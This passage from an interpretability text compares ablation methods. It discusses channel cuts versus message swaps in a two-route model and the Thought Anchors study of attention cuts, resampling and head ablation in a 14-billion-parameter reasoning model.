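He and Wu also built a trained version of the A-or-B example. They added a second route between the two modules and zeroed the channel on half of the training examples, so that either route could support the answer.

| Condition | Correct answers out of 512, first model | Correct answers out of 512, second model |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 364 | 363 |
| Channel zeroed | 342 | 357 |
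| Second route zeroed | 363 | 366 |
| Both zeroed | 120 | 147 |
| Channel content from another input | 268 | 279 |

Zeroing only the channel reduces the number of correct answers by just 22 and 6, and zeroing only the second route barely reduces it, so each route seems nearly unnecessary when cut alone. Zeroing both reduces it by 244 and 216.

The message swap shows that the models still use the channel when the second route is available. It changed 76 and 134 outputs to the combined answer, while random changes of the same size did so in 3 and 2 cases. The models had been trained to work without the channel, so replacing its content with zeros disrupts them unusually little. When the replacement was content from another input, the models lost 96 and 84 correct answers, but part of that loss probably came from misleading information, so it does not measure how much the models need the channel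 either.

The swap shows whether the network is using a source, even when another route could replace it, while the joint cut shows what the network needs. If a single cut has no effect and the experimenter can construct suitable inputs, trying the swap next would be more informative than repeating the cut on more examples.

### Comparing a cut with rewritten reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, each source can be a whole sentence, and an experimenter can check an attention cut by changing the text itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences each.

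Their attention cut blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. They kept the text the same and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed.

For the comparison, they had the model rewrite the solution 100 times, starting from a given sentence. They kept the versions in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared them with 100 continuations that kept the original sentence. They measured the effect on a later sentence as the change in the probability that a sentence with a similar meaning appears. This method, called resampling, leaves the model's internal computation intact, so its results cannot come from the unusual internal states that a cut might produce.

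The two methods agreed weakly, with an average rank correlation across pairs of sentences of 0.20 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.27). The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions and rose to 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. It suggests that the cut detects something real, but a correlation of 0.20 is too weak to confirm any particular link between two sentences.

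One of their examples shows why the methods can differ. The model had to find the number of binary digits in the hexadecimal number 66666. It first got 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal digits, then proposed converting the number to decimal. That proposal greatly raised the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19. Most of its influence presumably passed through the calculations it led the model to write. Blocking attention to the proposal leaves those calculations in the text, whereas resampling can remove them too. The attention cut therefore measures something closer to a direct effect, while resampling measures a total effect.

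The cut did not clearly match the resampling effects better than attention weights did. Bogdan and colleagues scored each sentence by the attention it received from heads that focus on a few sentences. These scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the resampling effects and 0.19 with the effects of blocking attention. Neither figure is fully comparable with the 0.20 above, because both are based on individual sentences instead of pairs. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it receives, which could raise or lower the correlations.

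They then ablated the heads themselves on 32 problems, which the intact model answered with 64.1% accuracy. As a control, they removed the same number of other heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without the focused heads | Accuracy without the control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind caused no significant loss, and the difference between the two kinds was clear only when 512 were removed. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a long solution gives the model many chances to correct errors or recompute a result. If so, a model can compensate for an ablation in the text it writes as well as in its later layers. Measuring only the final answer would miss this, but checking whether the cut also makes the reasoning longer or adds corrections could reveal it.
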